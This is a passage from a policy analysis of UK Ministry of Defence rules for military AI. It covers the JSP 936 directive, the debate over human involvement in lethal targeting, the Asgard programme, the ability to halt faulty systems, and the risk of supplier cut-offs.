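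These cases support the critics' warning about speed. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* cites research suggesting that a team using the Maven Smart System, which NATO has bought, could make up to 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If ten people shared these decisions, each person would have 36 seconds per decision. In *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI*, Drone Wars UK similarly argues that faster targeting under the British Army's Asgard programme significantly erodes human oversight.

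But the same cases support part of the MOD's argument. If outdated data led to the strike on the school, the most important failure came before anyone looked at the target, and better data management might have saved the children when a hurried approval did not. Putting a person at the last step is therefore not enough. The cases do not support removing that step, however, because an analyst with five minutes and a recent photograph might still have caught the mistake.

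The July 2026 attack in which a Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians is closer to the critics' main fear. According to War on the Rocks, it was reportedly the first documented case of civilian deaths in Ukraine from a weapon with no human involvement. The attack shows that the danger is no longer hypothetical, but it is little evidence of how well British safeguards would work. The MOD supported its reply with a list of procedures but gave no case in which they had stopped a bad attack. Its position is coherent, but the public has to take much of it on trust.

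### The 2026 argument over who chooses targets

Pressure to loosen the policy became public at the end of May 2026, when the Financial Times published *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. It reported that some officials wanted human involvement in selecting and attacking targets to be optional because drone warfare had advanced so quickly. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the newspaper that there must be a human in the loop, but that the armed forces must be able to "take the human out of the loop when required". He said adversaries would not care about having one.

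If Carns meant that a missile may strike without a person approving the shot, the 2022 policy already allows this, provided that people have set suitable limits beforehand. His example of existing British missiles fits this reading, so he had good grounds for saying that his view did not contradict official policy. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports that he also promised Britain would keep to strict rules on autonomous weapons.

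The unnamed officials reportedly wanted to go further. If human involvement were optional, a commander could launch a weapon without anyone having chosen its area, time limit or type of target. The 2022 policy calls a weapon that works without context-appropriate involvement "not acceptable", so ministers would have to rewrite it to allow this. The officials may have meant only that approval of each target should be optional, which it already is.

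Official statements stayed close to the government's earlier position. Info7 reported that the government had recently told a UN body that Britain has no autonomous weapons operating outside human supervision and no plans for any. Taken literally, this is stricter than the 2022 policy, which does not always require supervision, but the Spanish-language report probably simplified the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement".

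The MOD may be rethinking its rules on autonomous systems. TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano* claims that the department began reviewing them in February 2026 because they were out of date. An Italian technology site is weak evidence for this, but the claim is consistent with the promise in the June open letter to develop the department's legal and ethical framework. The government has also become more ambitious about military AI since Andy Burnham became prime minister. In August he signed an agreement that lets Britain train its systems on Ukrainian battlefield data, and in September he announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy.

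Even so, Luke Pollard repeated the 2022 standard when he answered a parliamentary question about the November 2026 UN conference. Ministers and officials have debated a change and may be preparing one, but they have not published one.

The military case for a change is based largely on jamming, but jamming can also mislead an autonomous weapon. In May 2026 a Ukrainian drone hit an oil facility in Latvia by mistake. According to TecnoAndroid, one possible explanation is that Russian interference disrupted its autonomous systems. If so, the drone kept flying autonomously after the interference began but went off course.

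### David Omand's proposal for supervised autonomy

Sir David Omand, a former head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, made a more developed argument for autonomy soon after Carns spoke. In 2014 he had chaired a University of Birmingham commission that doubted whether autonomous weapons could safely tell civilians from combatants or judge proportionality as IHL requires. He told the Guardian that he had since changed his mind, according to a Russian-language summary of the interview on Mail.ru. He said modern war had become faster and that AI could now apply a moral framework to a drone's choice of target.

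Omand wanted engineers to put the rules that the armed forces already follow into a form that software can apply, rather than invent a new ethics for machines. The software would check whether a target is lawful, whether it has identified the target correctly, and whether civilians would die. A machine could then attack legitimate targets, including people, under some form of human supervision. According to reader.gr's *Ανησυχία για τα AI drones*, he thought relying on people for split-second decisions would probably cause much more collateral damage.

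Chris Cole, the director of Drone Wars UK, called this position absurd and dangerous. He replied that AI processes data and is not capable of judgement.

Researchers could test Omand's claim about collateral damage by giving trained officers and a machine the same thousand recorded situations, with the same few seconds for each, and comparing their mistakes. In their reported remarks, neither Omand nor Cole cited such a test. Cole may be right that software does not judge in any human sense, but that alone would not settle whether officers or machines make fewer fatal mistakes. Omand needs to show that the machine would do better than humans in a crowded town as well as against a salvo of missiles, where humans perform worst.

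Even a machine that passed such a test could act only on the information it had. In Attlee's example, the reason to spare the enemy unit was in an intelligence summary at headquarters. A drone that had never received the summary could not take that reason into account, whatever moral code it had been given, so someone who had read the summary would need a way to contact the drone.

It is unclear whether Omand's supervisor would have a veto. According to the Russian summary, he expects people to be "in the know", which is probably a translation of "on the loop". That phrase usually implies a veto, so the supervisor could abort an attack. But supervision can also mean watching a screen and reviewing the results afterwards. In their reported remarks, neither Omand nor Carns specified a power to abort an attack or deactivate a weapon.

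Both could add one without giving up their argument. A commander who expects heavy jamming or a mass missile attack might allow a system to fire without approval for the next hour. If the jamming stops after ten minutes, or a hospital ship comes into range, the commander should be able to require human approval again. Being able to reverse the decision makes it much safer to take a person out of the loop when required.

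## How far is JSP 936 being carried out, and can outsiders check?

Ministers answer calls for stricter control largely by pointing to the MOD's procedures, so it matters greatly whether staff follow them. The MOD has appointed the senior officers that JSP 936 requires and has published a summary of their first annual statements. The full statements and most of the guidance are internal, and there appears to be no public case of staff halting an AI system under paragraph 91. Outsiders can therefore confirm that the procedures exist but not that they work. The Army is already trying out targeting software that its headquarters may soon struggle to work without.

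### The senior officers' report

Paragraph 99 of the directive requires the executive board of each major MOD organisation to give the second permanent secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance, supported by auditable evidence. The MOD summarised the first statements in October 2025. By then 17 organisations had a RAISO, including the three armed services, the Defence Safety Authority and the Oil and Pipeline Agency.

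The organisations assessed themselves. The MOD does not describe a common scale for scoring them, an independent audit or an inspection of any particular system. The MOD concludes that implementation is at "a formative stage". More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, so as many as eight had not. Some of those may have had little need to, because a minority reported that they were not yet using AI. The MOD also found that the level of governance matched the level of AI activity. Outsiders cannot test that finding, because the MOD does not give figures for how many AI systems each organisation has or how many have had an ethical risk assessment.

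The MOD was franker about what was missing, reporting that the biggest problem across all the statements was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people. Organisations also urgently needed more consistent contract terms, and the MOD was still turning its general policy into guidance for particular uses. These gaps affect whether anyone would stop a faulty system. Someone has to be skilled enough to notice that a recognition tool is making too many mistakes, and the contract has to give that person access to the supplier's data. Contracts were still a problem in 2026, when CSIS included redesigning them in its six recommendations on how the MOD buys AI.

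The officers' report contains nothing about halting, suspending or withdrawing a system, so a reader of the published summary could not tell whether the Army had, for example, grounded an entire type of drone that year. The report mentions AI incidents only in passing, as something that working-level officers can report, and gives no number. The MOD also promises to act on "the report's recommendations", but the published text does not list them. An internal version may list them, but a member of Parliament would need a public list to check a year later whether the MOD had carried them out.

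The statements are annual, so a second round should have been ready by autumn 2026. The MOD does not appear to have published a 2026 edition of the report. Not publishing one would not break the directive, which requires the statements but not a public summary.

### How two organisations began, and what the ethics panel questioned

The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024) cover a 24 May 2024 meeting of the panel, a group of outside experts and officials. JSP 936 was then in force inside the department but not yet public. The Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency, which the MOD considered frontrunners, explained how they were applying it.

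The Army was setting up an AI centre to help its responsible officer oversee risk and ethical assurance. One of the centre's jobs was to build a comprehensive understanding of the Army's AI projects, which suggests that the Army did not have one yet. Headquarters needs that understanding to withdraw AI from use, because it can't recall software that it doesn't know a unit is running.

The Submarine Delivery Agency preferred to fit AI into its existing safety and governance processes, including its limits on tolerable risk, which is probably the easier route for an organisation with a strong safety culture. It also repeated the public commitment to keep human control of nuclear weapons at all times. But according to the minutes, both presentations were about preparations, and neither described an AI system that had gone through the new process.

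Panel members warned that ethical risk assessments could become a "tick-box exercise", and said that safety cases might need reassessing as circumstances change. They thought commanders would need more than a basic training package. They also wanted suppliers to build in "a dial for human involvement", so that users could set the right limits instead of receiving a system that is either on or off. On an armed drone, the settings might range from a person approving each shot, to a person being able to veto shots, to the drone firing within preset limits without further human input. The dial would be much more useful if the operator could restore more human control during the flight, but the minutes do not specify whether this would be possible.

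The panel then discussed urgent capability requirements, the MOD's fast route for buying equipment that forces need for current operations. Members said that rushed testing makes it harder to judge how predictable a system is, and that better explanations of its behaviour might have to compensate. They questioned trading robustness and reliability for speed. Explanations seem a weak substitute, since they do not let an operator turn back a drone heading for a school.

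The panel met in February 2025 and not again until December, so it was inactive when the officers' report came out. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record members asking for more frequent meetings. Officials also asked members for ideas on a planned update of the MOD's policy. One suggestion was to establish ways "for the human to disagree with the machine". Another was to emphasise that the policy works alongside NATO's principles, which would draw attention to governability and its example of deactivation. The minutes record no commitment to adopt either suggestion.

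In June 2026 the UK government announced a new AI Expert Advisory Group, "building on the foundations" of the ethics panel. It is unclear whether the group will replace the panel, or whether it will publish minutes. If it replaces the panel and meets in private, outsiders will lose one of their few ways to see how the MOD applies its rules.

### What is public

| Material | Public status in early December 2026 |
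|---|---|
| Part 1 of JSP 936 | Version 1.1 of November 2024; no later version apparent |
| Part 2 of JSP 936 | Closed to the public when last described |
| Annual statements of ethical assurance | Summary for 2025 only |
| Ethical risk ratings of named weapons or targeting tools | None apparent |
| Halts under paragraph 91 | None apparent |
| Ethics panel minutes | Published, without naming who made most of the points |

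The UK Ministry of Defence said in its cover note to the directive that it planned to develop Part 2 during 2024. Meanwhile, staff could use preliminary versions of a risk management framework, a template model card, sets of assurance questions and a collection of case studies. The page for project teams describes Part 2 as closed but adds that the ministry's position "may change in the future". There is a good case for changing it, because a blank template would not help an enemy. Without the risk framework, outsiders also cannot tell what makes a weapon's risk Severe rather than Major, and that rating decides who has to approve the weapon.

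The review of Part 1 fell due in November 2026, two years after version 1.1. If the two years run from the internal edition, which staff had before the panel met in May 2024, the review was due about six months earlier. No new version has appeared, but the MOD may still have met the deadline, because it promised to review the directive, not necessarily to change it. Officials may also be waiting for the department's new strategic approach to AI. Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, the head of the armed forces, said in June that this would come out later in the year (*Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week*, 2026).

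The lack of any disclosed halt is harder to interpret. Perhaps no system has gone wrong badly enough to need halting. Staff may also have switched off faulty tools without treating it as a paragraph 91 matter, or the cases may be secret. Paragraph 91 does not require anyone to tell Parliament or the public about a halt. However, under paragraph 95, evidence of ethical development and use "must" be communicated appropriately, with as much transparency as security allows. The MOD could partly meet this requirement by publishing a yearly count, for example that staff halted four systems and returned three to use after review. An enemy would learn very little from that. If the count were zero across several hundred systems, that would be a reason to ask how closely anyone was monitoring them.

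Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* comes with a list of 26 MOD programmes that are developing AI for warfighting. The list helps outsiders work out which programmes to ask about, but it doesn't show how the MOD rated their risks. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, raises concerns about secrecy, private contractors and weak safeguards. The secrecy is easier to demonstrate than the weak safeguards, because it would hide strong safeguards too.

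A freedom of information request also revealed in November 2026 that the MOD does not centrally track the use of AI in policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what the AI produces (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). This finding concerns paperwork and does not show that AI in weapons goes untracked. The MOD can disclose AI use in documents when it chooses, as in the note at the end of the officers' report, which states that people wrote the report and used AI tools for spell checks and summarisation.

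Disclosure is also easiest where AI is least dangerous. The Single Source Regulations Office (SSRO), which oversees defence contracts awarded without competition, is one of the 17 organisations with a RAISO. Its website describes how it is starting to use Microsoft's office assistant and the safeguards it has in place (SSRO, 2026). There seems to be no equivalent page for the Army's targeting software.

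### Asgard

Asgard would be a good test of the directive because it combines fast decisions, lethal consequences and many suppliers. The MOD announced the programme in October 2024 and has said it is supported by more than £1 billion in funding. The 26 companies named in January 2026 range from the weapons companies Anduril and Helsing to BT and Deloitte. They have four-year contracts under a purchasing framework with five categories of work, including data integration, applications, and computing equipment for use near the front. Computer Weekly could not establish how much each company would receive.

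Knighton said in June that soldiers in Estonia were proving and developing Asgard, which uses large language models and AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves). He added that military uses of AI in Britain remained small in scale and to some extent experimental.

Under the directive, each of Asgard's AI uses should have an ethical risk rating and a written account of where people are involved, but none of this appears to be public. It is also unclear how the MOD divides the programme for rating. If one tool sorts sensor reports and another ranks possible targets, each might be rated Moderate on its own, even though a mistake by the sorting tool can put a farmhouse at the top of the other tool's list. The directive also doesn't make clear whether "AI in kinetic effects", a category that gets special attention, includes software that recommends a strike or only the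 weapon.

Chris Cole of Drone Wars UK argued that speeding up targeting decisions will "inevitably" mean more civilian casualties. Computer Weekly asked the MOD what it was doing to prevent this and received no response, though that is poor evidence that no safeguards exist.

Whether he is right depends on how headquarters use the time they save, so more casualties are not inevitable. Suppose a headquarters' analysts have ten hours a day between them to check proposed targets. With 20 targets, each gets 30 minutes. If software raises the number to 200 and nobody hires more analysts, each gets 3 minutes. If the commander caps the number at 40, each gets 15 minutes, and the analysts may have better information than before.

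Most of the pressures push in the direction Cole fears, though. The government wants a tenfold increase in the armed forces' lethality over ten years, which is hard to reconcile with a low cap on targets. A recent American case also supports him. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes a Bloomberg investigation into the strike on a school in Iran. Officials told Bloomberg that staff had reassessed and approved more than a thousand potential targets in days, work that had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts.

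### Switching off software that a headquarters needs

A planning tool can be shut down as quickly after five years as on the day it arrives, but doing so is more disruptive by then. Knighton complained that military headquarters had "ballooned in size" and said, "We want them to be technology enabled by people." The work is to begin at the Permanent Joint Headquarters, which runs British operations overseas, with several AI agents working together on plans.

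Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 planners once needed 24 hours to produce a plan, or 1,440 hours of work. New software lets them do it in 4 hours. If the software fails in its first week, all 60 planners are still there, and the next plan takes 24 hours, a delay of 20 hours. The headquarters then cuts its planners to 20, who also finish in 4 hours with the software. If it fails after the cut, the 20 planners need 72 hours to do the same work, a delay of 68 hours. The delay could be longer if they have forgotten how to plan by hand or if the work can't be divided evenly among them.

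An officer who suspects a fault will find the tool much easier to switch off in the first case. In the second, the officer may reasonably fear that three days without a plan would lead to more deaths than a flawed plan. Paragraph 91 imposes the same duty in both cases, but in the second the officer has a much stronger reason to judge that the risk is not yet unacceptable.

The MOD can limit this dependence by keeping enough planners and making them practise. In their June letter, the MOD's leaders promise that all major exercises will include AI-enabled elements. They do not promise a day without AI in any exercise, though the directive calls training for older ways of working essential. Adding such a day would cost little and would also show how dependent a headquarters had become.

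Shutting down a tool does not remove its earlier output, and in Asgard other tools may already have used that output. If the sorting tool labels a barn as a command post, a second tool may rank it and a third may plan the route for a strike. Staff need a record of which later products used the label so that they can correct them. At the December 2025 panel meeting, someone suggested that future doctrine could cover this kind of tracking, which implies that existing doctrine does not cover it adequately.

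Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told the same meeting that wrong information from such software causes harm only when a person believes it and acts on it. He concluded that safeguards must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the output. Giving users that ability is a useful alternative to shutting down the whole tool, because an analyst with other information about the barn could remove it from the list and keep using the software.

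### The Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce

The taskforce launched in June 2026 could bring such dependence sooner, because automated planning and intelligence analysis are among its four priorities. Its exemptions from standard controls raised the question of whether it must follow JSP 936. The UK government says the taskforce will work "within strict policies and assurance processes". Knighton is more specific about its freedoms, saying it can recruit outside the standard process, contract and spend "without multiple layers of approvals", and take problems directly to senior decision-makers.

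None of these is an exemption from ethical assessment, so the directive presumably still applies. But the committee that approves investments may also be the one that considers a Major ethical risk. If the taskforce can spend without going to that committee, it may also skip the ethical review. The MOD could solve this by giving the review to another body, but neither the announcement nor the speech names one.

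The taskforce reports directly to Knighton, the head of the armed forces, so a warning about a faulty drone swarm could reach him in a day. That could make the taskforce's projects safer, but his response is harder to predict. He described the taskforce as "reframing the risk balance" and said that greater opportunities justify greater risks. That is a normal attitude for a commander in war, and the directive allows trade-offs with military effectiveness. But his view is in tension with the ethics panel's 2024 advice not to give up reliability for speed.

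### When a supplier can switch the system off

British forces may also lose a system they want to keep running, which is the "kill switch" worry in Westminster. War on the Rocks attributes this worry partly to Britain's lack of leverage over the companies that make the most capable models, and warns that a system could be disrupted by accident as well as cut off deliberately.

How suddenly this could happen depends on where the model runs. If it runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can end the service by closing the account. If the MOD has a copy on its own computers, the supplier may be unable to turn it off, unless the software has to check its licence online. The supplier could still withhold updates, and the model would gradually fall behind the enemy's tactics.

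Two clauses of the JSP 936 directive bear on the risk of a sudden cut-off from an AI system. Under paragraph 203, contracts "should" consider support throughout the system's life, including access to data, algorithms and the resulting models, and clear ownership of intellectual property. Under paragraph 204, teams assessing foreign export controls "should" include data, algorithms and models, so that the MOD has the "Freedom of Action to maintain, modify, upgrade and operate the AI". The word "operate" is broad enough to cover a cut-off, but neither clause is compulsory, and neither provides for a notice period or a fallback model.

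In the June letter, the MOD's leaders want to avoid being locked into one supplier, but they also want Washington's help in gaining access to the leading American models. Using several suppliers protects the MOD if one goes bankrupt or raises its prices, but it gives much less protection if all of them are American and the United States government restricts exports.

A British supplier reduces that risk. On 2 December 2026 the government announced that Arondite, a British company, would help the MOD integrate AI as part of the taskforce's work, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*. The contract comes from a £180 million scheme that lets companies keep the intellectual property they create. This is compatible with paragraph 203, which calls for clear ownership but not specifically MOD ownership. The MOD would still need the right to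 keep running and repairing the software if Arondite failed or a foreign buyer took it over.

A supplier's ability to cut off a model can also be useful. If a company discovers that someone has tampered with its model, it can stop every copy it hosts within minutes, far faster than a warning could pass through 17 organisations. But the company may not know that a brigade is using the model to track incoming missiles at that moment. A sensible contract would have the supplier warn the MOD immediately and let the MOD decide when to switch, perhaps to an older version it has already tested.

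Practising without the software also helps here. A headquarters that can manage for a few days with maps, radios and enough trained planners can take a faulty tool out of use. A supplier or foreign government would also have much less to threaten that headquarters with.
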